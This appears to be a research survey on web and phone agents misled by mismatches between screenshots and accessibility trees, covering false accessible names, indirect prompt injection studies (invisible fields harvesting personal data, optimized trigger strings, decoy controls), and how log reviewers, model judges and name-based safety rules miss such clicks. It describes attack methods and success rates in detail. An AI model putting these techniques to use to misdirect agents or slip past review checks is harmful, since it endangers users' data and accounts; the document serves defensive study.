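In a similar test on 120 web conflicts, the researchers compared GPT-5.4's clicks with its earlier answers about what the screen showed. It clicked the wrong element 65% of the time when it had followed the structured text, and 26% of the time when it had read the screen correctly. In all the remaining cases it reported that it could not find the element, so it never clicked the right one.

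### How the form of the action changes the result

Agents can identify the element they want to click in different ways. The researchers kept the model and the Android screens the same and changed only the form of the action. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with 256 items for each form:

| The agent identifies its target by | Followed the wrong text under conflict | Errors without a conflict |
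|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | 11% | 43% |
| Element id | 64% | 12% |
| Position in the list | 90% | 4% |
| Text label | 98% | 2% |

The wrong text had more influence the more directly the action referred to the list. The model can copy a phrase from the list to give a text label, but it has to find the target in the picture to give coordinates. A Playwright reference such as `e12` is most like an element id.

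UGround and Aguvis, two models specially trained to give coordinates, followed the wrong text on 2% to 7% of the items. OS-Atlas-7B also has special training but gives a position in the list, and it followed the wrong text on 96% to 97%.

Coordinates are not a simple solution, given the 43% error rate. Structured text also had advantages in later tests on ordinary pages. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 passed 90.4% of the tests with Browser-Use, a tool that gives agents the page's structure, and 83.8% with screenshots alone. The gap was wider in *WebPageBench* (2026) for Qwen3.8-27B, which scored about 74% to 76% with page structure and 48% with screenshots.

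### Elements that are not on the screen

Giving coordinates also didn't stop agents from clicking elements that exist only in the structured text. The researchers added such an element to the list and asked the agent to click it. The correct response would have been to report that the element was missing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B clicked it on 84% of the items when it gave coordinates and on 94% to 100% with the other forms. OS-Atlas-7B clicked it on at least 96% of the items, whatever the form.

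Ghost entries in real app data had a similar effect. The researchers took 250 Android elements that the annotations in Li's collection marked as invalid or as background. Two people checked each element, and both judged it absent from the screen in only 114 cases, which shows that the annotations are noisy. Three of the open models reported these 114 missing elements as visible 75% to 99% of the time.

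Qwen3-VL-30B did so only 19% of the time, though it followed outdated web text on 76% of the stale items. The older and smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so on 99% of the ghost items but followed outdated text on only 38% of the stale ones. A newer model can therefore improve on one kind of conflict and get worse on another.

### Tasks with several steps

An agent that makes a wrong click might notice and correct it. To test this, the researchers gave three open models 62 web tasks of up to six clicks each. They swapped the text only at the first step, and everything the agent saw after that was correct.

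The models completed 77% to 86% of the tasks without a swap and 21% to 29% with one. After a wrong click, they recovered 41% to 63% of the time on tasks that normally took one click, but at most 3% of the time on tasks that needed two or more.

This result may depend heavily on the tasks. Nearly half of the 62 tasks required the agent to click buttons in a set order, and a wrong first click may be impossible to undo. On an ordinary website, an agent can often go back a page or reopen a menu.

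### Three defenses and what they cost

The researchers compared an unprotected agent with three defenses, using the four open models.

The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction to trust the screenshot over the structured text. For questions on the web items, it cut GPT-5.4's structure-following rate from 55% to 10%. Just putting the image before the text in the prompt cut it to 24%. But the instruction made almost no difference to where the open models clicked. The researchers argue that an agent that has to choose from a numbered list depends on the list's text whatever its instructions are. Since they tested the instruction on GPT-5.4 for questions and on the open models for clicks, some of the difference could come from the models.

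The certificate check tests whether the part of the screenshot where the agent is about to click shows the right target, and blocks the click if it does not. The idea comes from *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026), which proposes that an agent should need verified evidence, not just a model's statement, before it takes a sensitive action.

The consistency gate makes the same check, but when it fails, the gate searches the other elements on the screen for one whose picture matches. The table shows the results for swapped text on the web tasks:

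| Defense | Clicked the wrongly named element | All failures, including blocked clicks | Extra model calls per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–98% | 96–100% | 0 |
| Instruction to trust the screenshot | 92–97% | 95–100% | 0 |
| Certificate check | 22–38% | 96–100% | 1 |
| Consistency gate | 28–43% | 56–75% | 1.8–2.0 |

The certificate check prevents many wrong clicks, but the agent then does nothing, so the task still fails. The check also blocks correct clicks. Where there was no conflict, it raised the error rate to between 6% and 10% on the web tasks and as high as 48% on Android. This tradeoff may be acceptable for a payment or a deletion, but it probably isn't for routine browsing.

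The consistency gate was the only defense that also helped agents finish their tasks, though they still failed more than half the time. It worked less well on crowded Android screens, where it needed 3.3 to 5.5 extra calls per action and the agents failed on 68% to 94% of the items. The gate also relies on the positions in the list, so it would not protect agents if those positions were wrong.

### Limits of the experiment and tests of later models

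The OpenAI models were not tested on the live-website items, so the figures for real `aria-label` conflicts and stale snapshots come only from the four small open models. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the study, was tested only on the older set of 310 items.

The stale result is also based on just 42 items from 11 websites. The lower end of the reported 95% confidence interval is 75% for InternVL3-8B and 25% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These calculations treat the items as independent, but several tickers from one website probably resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger.

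Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on later models. The closest later test is *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026), which gave thirteen models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, the same web tasks with normal and misleading charts. Average success fell from 77% with the normal charts to 43% with the misleading ones. Because that test altered the image, it shows that newer models can still act on misleading evidence, but not whether they still copy wrong structured text.

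Models have also improved at operating software since GPT-5.4. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a set of programming tasks that involve using applications, GPT-6 Astra completed 59.9%, almost 18 percentage points more than GPT-5.6. It is still unclear how GPT-6 Astra would handle a screenshot and an accessibility tree that conflict.

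## Studies of deliberately false names

A false accessible name is useful for deception because it misleads software that reads the accessibility tree without changing what appears on screen. A button that shows "Delete account" but is named "Log in" looks normal to visitors and to anyone who later checks a screenshot.

Attacks of this kind have often worked in research. One got an agent to type personal data into an invisible field on up to 70% of the steps tested, and another made phone agents tap a decoy control on 67% of tasks. Both combined false labels with other tricks, so neither isolates the effect of a false name. On live websites, researchers have found thousands of hidden instructions for AI models, but there seems to be no published case of a visible control named to misdirect an agent.

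### False labels and embedded instructions

An accessible name can hold a false label, which misdescribes the control, or an embedded instruction to the model, which may not describe the control at all. Researchers call attacks that use embedded instructions indirect prompt injection. These attacks can work because a language model receives the user's request and the page's text together and may not distinguish between them.

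| | False label | Embedded instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "Delete account" has the name "Log in" | a button's name asks agents to press it before doing anything else |
| In a log | looks like an ordinary name | usually looks out of place |
| Search for typical attack phrases | misses it | may find it |

As a defense, developers can train a model to ignore instructions from web pages, but an agent has to believe most labels to use a page at all. Liao, Mo and colleagues (2025) warn in *EIA* that a model that ignored all such text would lose the descriptions of what each form field is for.

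### Personal data in an invisible field

In their Environmental Injection Attack, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Liao and colleagues added an invisible text field to copies of real web pages, with text that described it as the right place for a piece of the user's data. The text was partly a false label and partly guidance to the agent. In two of the attack's three versions, it was in an `aria-label`.

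The agent, SeeAct, chose each action in two stages. The model first looked at a screenshot and described the next step, such as typing the recipient's name. It then also received the page's HTML and picked the element that matched its description. The first stage worked normally because the invisible field barely changed the screenshot. In the second stage, the model often picked the false field.

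The researchers tested 177 steps that involved personal data. An attack succeeded if the agent chose the false field and typed the correct data into it. Each model faced 24 versions of the attack, which differed in the form of the field and its position on the page:

| Model | Steps right without an attack | Average attack success | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 78% | 42% | 70% |
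| Llava-1.6-Qwen-72B | 55% | 25% | 49% |
| Llava-1.6-Mistral-7B | 10% | 7% | 16% |

The 70% is therefore the attacker's best result, and GPT-4V's average was much lower. The smallest model's figures were probably low because it rarely found the right field, even on an unaltered page.

Three different warnings in the agent's instructions made almost no difference to GPT-4V. VirusTotal, a malware scanner, flagged none of the pages. After the agent typed the data, the page sent it off and removed the false field, and the agent usually continued its task.

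A later reader of the log would see the agent type a name into a field with a suitable label. The screenshot would look normal, and that field would no longer be on the live page. The page structure stored at that step would reveal the attack, because it would contain two fields for the recipient's name where the screenshot shows one. The next screenshot might also show the real field still empty.

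The attack requires control of the page, through a dishonest developer or a contaminated code library. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that someone with that much control could already steal whatever a user types into the real field. Ordinary attacks can't steal the agent's full task description, because the user never enters it on the page. The invisible field didn't capture this description either, because the stage that decided what to type received only the screenshot. When the researchers made the text faintly visible, GPT-4V disclosed the full description on up to 16% of steps, and the other two models never did.

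### Text that triggers a chosen action

In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) tested an agent that read the accessibility tree and ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They used an automated search to find strings that made the model produce a chosen action, such as clicking an advertisement or closing the tab. These strings work like embedded instructions, although they often don't read as normal sentences, and they aren't disguised as descriptions of a control.

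The researchers gave the agent 200 different requests on each of five real websites. The hidden string produced the chosen action for at least 83% of the requests on every site. It failed more often when the request had one obvious answer, such as clicking a particular logo.

The researchers also developed a string on 8 login pages and tested it on 11 others. The agent disclosed at least the username or the password on 6 of the 11 pages, including 3 where it disclosed both. With only 11 pages, a result of 6 is compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 83%.

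The strings did not work on two other small models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The search also uses a model's internal calculations, which are available for open models but not for most commercial ones. The 83% is therefore good evidence about one small model but weak evidence about agents in general.

In this agent's log, an action looks like `click('551')`, where 551 is an element's number in the tree. A reader who has only the actions can't tell what the agent clicked. If the log includes the tree, the reader can look up the number and may also notice the strange string, even if the page hid it from view.

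### Phone apps with hidden cues

In *When Agents See Differently*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) modified 13 open-source Android apps before installing them. They added a harmless decoy control and misleading text to each app, and counted an attack as successful if the agent selected the decoy. The text stayed the same whatever the user later asked for.

For agents that read accessibility text, the researchers added a decoy too small for most people to notice and changed the names of real controls. In one example, they put a warning in front of the word "Record" that made a recording button seem unavailable. Such a name would pass the containment test because it still contains the visible label.

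For agents that use screenshots, the researchers wrote the misleading text in nearly the background color. They put the decoy behind the phone's front camera, where a screenshot can include content that the display can't show.

The study tested five agents on 546 tasks, using GPT-4o, Qwen3.5-Flash and the small model Gemma 4 E4B. When the researchers edited the agents' input directly and counted only the first action, the agents chose the decoy 77.4% of the time on average. In running apps, with up to five actions, the average was 67.2%.

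When the researchers tried each strategy separately, false claims about the app's state worked best. Claims that the user had to do something before the app would work succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 21% for presenting the decoy as a shortcut and 12% for recommending it.

More reasoning made the attack succeed more often in the one combination of model and agent that the researchers tested, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite with AutoDroid. On tasks that the app supported, the attack's success rate in running apps rose from 43.3% with minimal reasoning to 79.1% with high reasoning. The researchers suggest that a model that reasons for longer may keep returning to the false text as evidence.

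Of 195 participants, 186 looked at screenshots and nine used an app. None mentioned the faint text unprompted, and 37% of those with screenshots couldn't see it even after the researchers told them where to look.

The log of a text-reading agent would show a tap on a plausible control that is hard to find in the screenshot. With a screenshot-based agent, the stored image contains the misleading text, and a reviewer might find it by raising the contrast. The image could even clearly show content behind the phone's camera, which the owner could not have seen. A stored screenshot is therefore good evidence of what the agent received, but the user may have seen something different.

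### Whether a screenshot helps

The most direct comparison is the TRAP benchmark, described by Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*. They built it on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail and LinkedIn. They put persuasive text with a button or link in places that ordinary users can edit, such as reviews and profiles. Agents clicked the button or link in 25% of 3,780 runs, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

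Those runs used only the accessibility tree. To find out whether that mattered, the researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on the calendar site with and without screenshots:

| The agent received | Runs | Clicked the injected control | Completed its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree only | 104 | 9 (8.7%) | 13 (12.5%) |
| Tree and screenshot | 105 | 11 (10.5%) | 9 (8.6%) |

The difference in clicks is not statistically significant, but the sample is too small to show that screenshots make no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 percentage points fewer clicks with a screenshot to 10 points more. The tree-only runs had 9 clicks, so a protective effect would have been significant only if the screenshot runs had 2 or fewer. Even if screenshots halved the attack's success, the difference would probably not have been significant.

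The comparison also provides little evidence about false names. A screenshot can reveal a false name only if it shows something that conflicts with the name. The injected text was ordinary page text, which would normally appear in both the tree and the screenshot.

The invisible text did not affect SeeAct's first stage, which used only the screenshot, but it did affect the second, which chose from the HTML. In the phone study, M3A, the agent that used both text and screenshots, still chose the decoy on 75% to 98.5% of tasks in running apps, depending on the model and the type of task. That study did not compare M3A's results with and without screenshots, so it can't show whether screenshots reduced the danger. The July 2026 experiment with swapped text showed that agents with a screenshot can still follow a false entry when they choose from a list.

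The logs that Korgul and colleagues publish do not always include the agent's reason for clicking. After scrolling through an email six times, GPT-5 clicked the injected button without giving a reason, leaving only the action `click("1063")`. In a similar case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the button would reveal the email's content, which shows how the text misled it. Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked an injected link in one run and dismissed it as a distraction in another under the same conditions, so repeating a task may not reproduce the error.

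### False pictures and true names

The screenshot can also be false while the accessibility tree is correct. In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built a security dashboard with one button to acknowledge an alert and another to reset an administrator's credentials. Compromised agent software swapped the pictures of the two buttons in the screenshot before the model received it, but left the real page unchanged. The model chose what looked like the acknowledge button, and the click opened the dialog for resetting the credentials.

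An agent of this kind records a click as screen coordinates, such as `click(450,320)`, which don't identify the control without a picture of the screen. If the log stores the altered screenshot, the agent will appear to have clicked the harmless button. The accessibility tree would show the correct name at that position, unless the compromised software had altered the tree too.

Liu and colleagues argue that such a click looks like an ordinary mistake, and cite a benchmark in which 56.7% of agents' actions missed their targets. The click should look less like a mistake as agents get more accurate, especially if it lands on the most powerful button on the page.

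A web page can produce a false picture without any access to the agent's software. A font is a table that assigns a shape to each character, and a site can supply its own. The font could draw an "a" wherever the document has an "e", and change two other letters as well:

```
letters in the document:  S e n d
shapes on the screen:     S a v e
```

If this button sends a message, its accessible name, "Send", is correct and the screen is wrong. None of the studies above tested agents on such a font, but an agent that relies on the tree should get the right word. A person or a screenshot-based agent would see "Save". The record would look the same as that of a button with a false `aria-label`:

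| | False name | False font |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Save | Save |
| Accessibility tree | `button "Send"` | `button "Send"` |
| What the button does | saves | sends |
| Containment test | fails | passes |

The button with the false font passes the test because the test compares the accessible name with the letters in the document rather than the letters shown on screen. A reviewer can't always trust the screenshot or always trust the accessibility tree, because the screenshot is misleading for this button and the tree is misleading for the button with the false name. To tell the two cases apart, the reviewer needs the HTML and the font, or evidence of what the click did.

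Look-alike characters cause a smaller version of the same problem. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found a scam page that replaced Latin letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets and put invisible characters inside words. Searching the log for the normal spelling would miss these words, even though they look right to the person searching.

Pictures can also carry instructions. Willison describes a demonstration by the browser company Brave against Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, in which a screenshot contained instructions too faint for people to see.

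### Cases outside research

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report the largest count of embedded instructions on the web in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. Other sources brought the total to 15,387 instructions, about 70% of them in parts of a site that browsers never display. Some were in the `alt` text of images, which browsers use to compute accessible names.

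Many of these instructions told AI systems to produce nonsense, and others tried to stop them from copying content or to expose visitors as bots. Most were not attempts to steal anything. The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of such instructions, so they could not have found a button labelled "Delete account" whose accessible name was "Log in".

Security companies have found more harmful examples. Unit 42 reported a page with 24 hidden prompts meant to get a fraudulent advertisement past an AI reviewer, but knew of no confirmed success against a working review system. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* includes attempts at financial fraud and data destruction. A summary by Particle News lists "accessibility layers" among the places where attackers hid the text, but does not specify which attributes they used. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt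 Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as finding mostly pranks and experiments, though the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

All these reports concern embedded instructions. The keyword-stuffed labels that Roselli has seen are deliberate too, but their purpose is to attract traffic.

Many models now resist the instructions found on live sites. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages containing such instructions. The models followed the instructions in 3.9% of runs with plain text and 1.1% of runs with Playwright snapshots. Security Affairs' *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* reports that 4 of 26 models failed a test based on one live campaign and 2 failed a test based on another.

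A model that resists instructions may still accept a false label, because the label contains no instruction. None of the studies of false labels tested the strongest models of late 2026, so how those models would respond to a well-chosen false name is unknown.

The lack of documented cases is also only weak evidence that nobody uses false names. *A Whole New World (2025)* describes how a site can recognize an AI agent from its browser's characteristics and send it a different version of the page. A crawler might never receive the version with false names, and a reviewer who later opens the address in an ordinary browser may get a page with accurate names.

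## Reviewing a recorded click when its name may be wrong

Suppose a user's account has disappeared, and the agent's log contains the line `click button "Archive account"`. The page had this button:

```html
<button aria-label="Archive account">Delete account</button>
```

```
screen:  Delete account
tree:    button "Archive account"
```

The log line correctly gives the button's accessible name, but it doesn't prove that those words were on the screen, that the click archived the account, or that the agent ever received the name. To settle these questions, a reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the accessible name. That rules out several fields of a typical action record, because they only repeat it.

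### The record of a Playwright click

Playwright's MCP server gives a language model a set of tools for operating a browser. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to outside software. In the formats that Playwright documents, a record of the example click could look like this:

```
page state before the click:
  - button "Archive account" [ref=e12]: Delete account

call:
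  browser_click { element: "Archive account button", target: "e12" }

generated code:
  await page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Archive account' }).click();
```

The `target` is the element's reference. Playwright's *Interaction*, an older description of the tool, calls this parameter `ref`. Playwright returns a snapshot of the page after the click, so a reviewer has to look up `e12` in the previous snapshot. The agent can also pass a selector instead of a reference, such as `getByRole('button', { name: 'Archive account' })`, which puts the accessible name in the call.

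The `element` field is an optional description that the model writes. Glama's *browser_click*, a directory entry for the tool, explains that the description is "used to obtain permission to interact with the element". If the model copied the description from the accessibility tree, the person asked for permission reads "Archive account button" and approves a deletion. The approval is evidence that the person wanted to archive the account, but not that the button archived it.

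The generated code is a by-product for people who write automated tests. According to Playwright's *Testing & Assertions*, each tool response includes code for the action it performed, and the examples find buttons and checkboxes by role and name. Running this code again on the same page will reach the same mislabeled button, which may seem to confirm that the log was right.

One of Playwright's checking tools, `browser_verify_element_visible`, has the same weakness. It searches for an element by role and accessible name, so it should report success for a button named "Archive account" even though nobody can see those words. `browser_verify_text_visible` is more useful here because it searches for text on the page. It should find "Delete account" but not "Archive account", unless those words appear elsewhere.

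How much of this survives depends on the settings. The option `--save-session` stores the tool calls, the responses and what the browser looked like, according to Playwright's *Traces and Screenshots*. Other options, listed in Playwright's *Configuration*, leave out snapshots, images or generated code, and a size limit can make the server delete old files. Without the snapshot, `e12` alone doesn't identify the control that was clicked.

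### The record of a BrowserGym click

BrowserGym is a framework that researchers use to run web agents on benchmarks. It prints the accessibility tree with one indented line per element, as Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, describe. A benchmark built on it can also keep the model's own words. The trajectories that Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TIMEWARP*, collected contain what the agent observed at each step, followed by its action, thinking, plan and memory. In this style, the example could read:

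```
[551] button 'Archive account'
    StaticText 'Delete account'

thinking:  I need to archive the account, so I will click "Archive account".
action:    click('551')
```

The agent's thinking repeats the name, so it cannot confirm that the name is correct. But it helps explain the click, because it suggests that the agent relied on the name and ignored the text below it.

Element numbers can change whenever a page reloads. Hajimiri and colleagues found that this often broke a method called ASI, which saves sequences of clicks as reusable functions. After the first click in a function, a saved number may belong to a different element or to none. With GPT-5.4-mini on a test shop, 72% of new functions failed immediately when ASI checked them, and changed numbers were a common cause. A reviewer who looks up `551` in the tree from another step can likewise find a different element and wrongly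 blame the agent for clicking it.

The table summarizes what each field can contribute.

| Field | Where its content comes from | Can it reveal the wrong name? |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the tree | accessible name | no |
| Reference or element number | the browser tool's numbering | no, but it identifies the element |
| Model's description or thinking | whatever the model read | only if it mentions the visible text |
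| Generated code | usually role and accessible name | no |
| Text below or after the name | the page's own text | yes |
| Screenshot | the rendered page | yes |
| Page state after the click | the result of the click | often |

If the tree, description, thinking and code all contain "Archive account", the reviewer still has only one piece of evidence, in four copies.

### What the click did

Neither a button's visible label nor its accessible name proves what the button does. The visible label is usually the better guide, because sighted users would notice if a button labeled "Delete account" only archived accounts. But developers sometimes forget to update the visible label too.

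The page state after the click is more direct evidence. A heading that reads "Your account has been deleted" would be nearly conclusive evidence of deletion. The account's absence from a list would be weaker evidence, since archiving could also remove it from the list. By default, Playwright waits half a second for an action's effects to settle, so a slow deletion may not appear until a later snapshot.

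Network traffic can be even clearer. Playwright has a tool that lists the requests a page has sent, and a request such as `DELETE /account` shows the operation without using either label. The website's own records would be best, if the reviewer can get them. Until one of these sources is available, the reviewer should write only that the agent clicked a button named "Archive account", without stating what the click did.

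### What the agent was told and whether it erred

An agent that received only the accessibility tree read that the button archives the account. If its user had asked for that, the click was reasonable and the error was in the page. The click was somewhat less reasonable if the tree also contained the line `StaticText 'Delete account'`, because a careful agent would have taken that as a warning and stopped before an action that might be permanent.

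An agent that worked only from screenshots saw "Delete account" and clicked at that position on the screen. The logging software may have looked up the element there and recorded its accessible name, which the agent never received. If the user wanted to archive the account, the agent made a serious error that looks correct in the log. The same click looks wrong in the log even if the user wanted to delete the account and the agent was right.

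Some agents receive screenshots with numbered boxes drawn over the page. Vardanyan describes this method: the model answers with an instruction like "click 5", and software finds the element with that number. A reviewer needs the numbered image, because a plain screenshot does not show which box was 5.

An agent that received both the tree and a screenshot had two conflicting texts. It could have noticed the conflict, so a wrong click is at least partly its own error, though in the July 2026 experiment models often followed false text when they had to choose from a list. The verdicts also depend on the user's request:

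| The agent received | The user asked to archive | The user asked to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Names from the tree only | reasonable click, misled by the page | unexplained click that happened to work |
| Screenshot only | error, hidden by the log | correct click, but the log suggests an error |
| Both | missed a conflict it could have noticed | correct click, probably based on the screenshot |

So the reviewer has to know what kind of agent made the click before judging it. A tree stored for every step does not prove that the model received it, because the software may have saved the tree only for debugging. If someone kept the model's input, the reviewer can check whether the tree is in it.

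Later steps can change the reviewer's conclusion. If the page opened a dialog that read "Permanently delete this account?" and the agent pressed "Yes", the wrong name explains why the agent opened the dialog but not why it confirmed the deletion.

### Text stored beside the name

The quickest way to find the mismatch is to compare the button's name with the text nested under it in the accessibility tree. That text may be missing, though, because accessibility trees are long and developers often remove text that looks redundant before they pass a tree to a model.

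Hajimiri and colleagues published a pruning rule that happens to keep the evidence in this example. Their program removes a piece of text only if the name of the element directly above it contains exactly the same characters. It never removes text from headings, paragraphs and a few similar elements, and before comparing, it strips out most of the special characters that icon fonts use. These are its results for buttons or links:

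| Visible text | Accessible name | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Delete account | Archive account | the text stays |
| Delete | Delete draft only | the text disappears |
| Discover It | Discover Italy | the text disappears |
| ACT rules | act Rules | the text stays |

In a tree pruned this way, any text left under a button is worth checking. W3C's containment test is slightly different, since it would fail "Discover Italy" and pass "act Rules".

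The rule saves money and has little effect on the agent's success rate. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of ten steps per task, pruning cut token use by 6% to 17% on four test websites and changed success rates by between −0.2 and +2.9 percentage points. A simpler program that removed all text from inside buttons would probably save a similar amount, but it would also remove "Delete account" from the record.

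If a button's label is a picture, or if the developer used `aria-hidden` on the words, the accessibility tree contains no label text to compare with the name.

### The source of the name

A record can also store where the name came from. Chrome's debugging protocol, the interface through which other programs inspect and control the browser, can list every candidate for a name. In simplified form, the list for the example button would be:

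```
aria-labelledby   (not set)
aria-label        "Archive account"    used
content           "Delete account"     overridden
```

This list contains both texts and shows why the browser chose the wrong one. On Linux, the accessibility interface offers less detail. Browsers can add an `explicit-name` attribute to a control whose author set the name separately, so a reviewer can see that the name may differ from the content.

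Many icon buttons need an `aria-label`, so finding one is a reason to check the name but doesn't suggest that it is wrong. The snapshot format in Playwright's *Snapshot testing* doesn't include the source of a name, so anyone who wants it has to save it at the time of the click or reconstruct it later from the stored HTML.

### A crop of the control

A small picture of the button is the easiest evidence for a person to check. Playwright can add each element's position and size to its snapshots with the option `--snapshot-boxes`, and the reviewer can cut that area out of a screenshot:

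```
snapshot:    button "Archive account" [ref=e12] [box=40,600,160,32]
screenshot:  2 image pixels for each page pixel
crop:        starts at 80,1200 and measures 320 × 64
```

Playwright measures the box in CSS pixels from the top left corner of the visible part of the page, so the numbers need scaling on a high-resolution screen, as above. The screenshot also has to come from just before the click, with the page scrolled to the same place. Otherwise the crop may show a neighboring button.

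For a text field, the crop should include some space above and to the left, where the visible label usually is. The crop also shows details that the tree cannot capture, such as labels that are pictures, words added by a stylesheet, or a dialog covering the button. A font that displays different letters from those in the underlying text would still mislead the reviewer.

A person watching the agent live can also read the control's visible label before the click. The tool `browser_highlight`, described in Playwright's *Debugging Tools*, outlines the element the agent intends to click.

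### The containment test as a log filter

Nobody wants to look at a crop for every click in a long log. A program can first apply the comparison from W3C's *Visible label is part of accessible name* to the stored text and pick out the clicks that most need attention:

```
for each click in the log:
    state  = the page state just before the click
    target = the element in state that the click refers to

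    if target is not found:
        report "cannot check"
    else if target has no name:
        report "name missing"
    else:
        label = words(text stored inside target)
        name  = words(name of target)

        if label is empty:
            report "cannot check"
        else if label is an unbroken run of words within name:
            report "pass"
        else:
            report "possible mismatch"
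```

The function `words` splits each text the way W3C's test does. In the example, the filter compares `delete | account` with `archive | account` and reports a possible mismatch.

The filter should run on the complete tree. In a pruned tree, an empty label can mean either that the button showed only an icon or that the pruning program removed matching text, and the filter cannot distinguish these cases.

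Like W3C's test, the filter passes a button that shows "Delete" but is named "Delete draft only". It also passes a button whose visible text and name are both outdated. It usually puts text fields under "cannot check" because their labels are beside them, but it may instead compare the name with what someone typed into the field.

The false alarms include harmless differences, such as "Log in" for "Sign in" or a notification counter missing from the name. The filter also flags some words that only screen readers receive, because they are in the tree but not on the screen.

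A made-up example shows what this means for a log of 200 clicks. Suppose 4 of the clicks were on controls whose names misdescribed what they did. For 60 clicks the record has no text to compare, and these include one of the 4. Among the other 140, the filter catches two misleading names, passes one, and raises a false alarm for 7 of the 137 harmless ones:

| Result | Clicks | Misleading names among them |
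|---|---|---|
| Possible mismatch | 9 | 2 |
| Pass | 131 | 1 |
| Cannot check | 60 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 4 |

The reviewer finds half of the misleading names by looking at 9 crops. Looking at the 60 uncheckable clicks as well, for a total of 69 crops, could reveal a third. The last misleading name is among the 131 passes, and a random sample of 20 passes would have only a 15% chance of including it. It makes more sense to check every click that could have deleted, paid for, sent or published something, whatever the filter reported. No survey gives the rates, so real logs could have very different numbers.

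### Automated reviewers

Many research teams use a language model to judge whether an agent completed its task. Such a judge can easily miss a wrong name. In the methods that Hajimiri and colleagues examined, the judge received the agent's reasoning and final answer, sometimes with a snapshot of the last page, but not the intermediate pages or the elements that the agent clicked. If the agent wrote that it had clicked "Archive account" and that the account was now archived, the judge would have little evidence to the contrary.

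These judges were often wrong even without any planted mismatch. One of the methods, ReasoningBank, uses a judge to sort an agent's attempts into successes and failures. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of the benchmark's own evaluator. For Gemini 3 Flash on the test shop, their percentages work out roughly as follows:

```
tasks                    187
judged successful         96   about 45 correctly
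judged failed             91   about 54 correctly
correct verdicts               about 99 of 187, or 53%
```

That is barely better than guessing. For GPT-5.4-mini on the same site, the judge was right on about 67% of tasks. Hajimiri and colleagues argue that a stronger model given the same incomplete evidence would have the same problem. Giving the judge every page in full could take hundreds of thousands of tokens for a ten-step task.

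Ishmam and Marino report a much better figure, with a GPT-5.1 judge agreeing with their fixed checks on 99.87% of the runs they collected to train other agents. But their tasks have known answers, and only 11 of the 768 runs were unsuccessful. A judge that approved every run would have agreed nearly 99% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the judge can detect failures.

A reviewing agent could instead open the page and look for wrong names itself. *Can Browser Agents Detect Accessibility Issues?* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest test of this, a benchmark from Microsoft researchers. Agents searched copies of four web applications for accessibility problems, and the researchers compared the agents' reports with those of experienced human testers. The category closest to name mismatches is links, where testers judged whether a link's text, accessible name,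 destination and surroundings made its purpose clear.

The agents did best when the researchers pointed them to one link and one question:

| Model | Found the problem in a given link | Found it when told only to check links | Correctly cleared a repaired link |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 30% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65% | 35% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 93% | 43% | 92% |

When asked to list every link problem on a page, the best model found 48% of the affected elements, and 43% of its reports were correct.

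Chen and colleagues then looked for the cause. Doubling the number of steps the agents could take did not consistently improve their results. Adding W3C's explanation of a keyboard rule to the prompt lowered GPT-5.5's rate of finding a given keyboard problem from 94% to 73%. Better evidence helped much more. When a program first recorded which controls the Tab key could reach, GPT-5.2 found 67% of keyboard problems, up from 10%, and 88% of its reports were correct, up from 47%.

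This suggests giving an automated reviewer one click at a time, with the lines from the tree, a crop and a direct question, such as whether the two texts describe the same action. Asking it to find anything suspicious in a whole log is closer to the list task, where the agents did badly. Reviewing single clicks will still produce false alarms. If Kimi-K2.6's 8% error rate on repaired links carried over to the 200 clicks above, the model would wrongly flag about 16 of the 196 harmless names.

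The benchmark did not test name mismatches separately or include the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may well do better, but they would still need a record that contains the visible text.

### Safety rules that match on names

Some agents have rules that stop them before a risky click. A simple rule might be:

```
if the target's name contains "delete":
    ask the user first
```

The rule fails for the example button because its name is "Archive account", so the agent clicks without asking and deletes the account. A list of permitted names has the same weakness, because "Archive account" could reasonably be on it. An archive button named "Delete account" would only make the agent ask an unnecessary question. Checking the visible text as well as the name would catch the example, if the agent's question shows the user both.

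*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) proposes rules that depend much less on names. Its system, SA-CUA, protects an agent from instructions that strangers plant in web pages and emails. It covers the whole screen by default and uncovers only the parts that the website's operator controls. The model that plans the agent's actions sees the uncovered parts, and the system blocks clicks and typing anywhere else.

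A language model writes the rules for what to uncover, but it does so without reading the page. The system replaces every name and text in the accessibility tree with a note of its length and keeps the role, identifier and class, a label that developers use mainly for styling. The example button would appear roughly like this:

```
before:  button  "Archive account"    id=account-action
after:   button  [name:length:15]     id=account-action
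```

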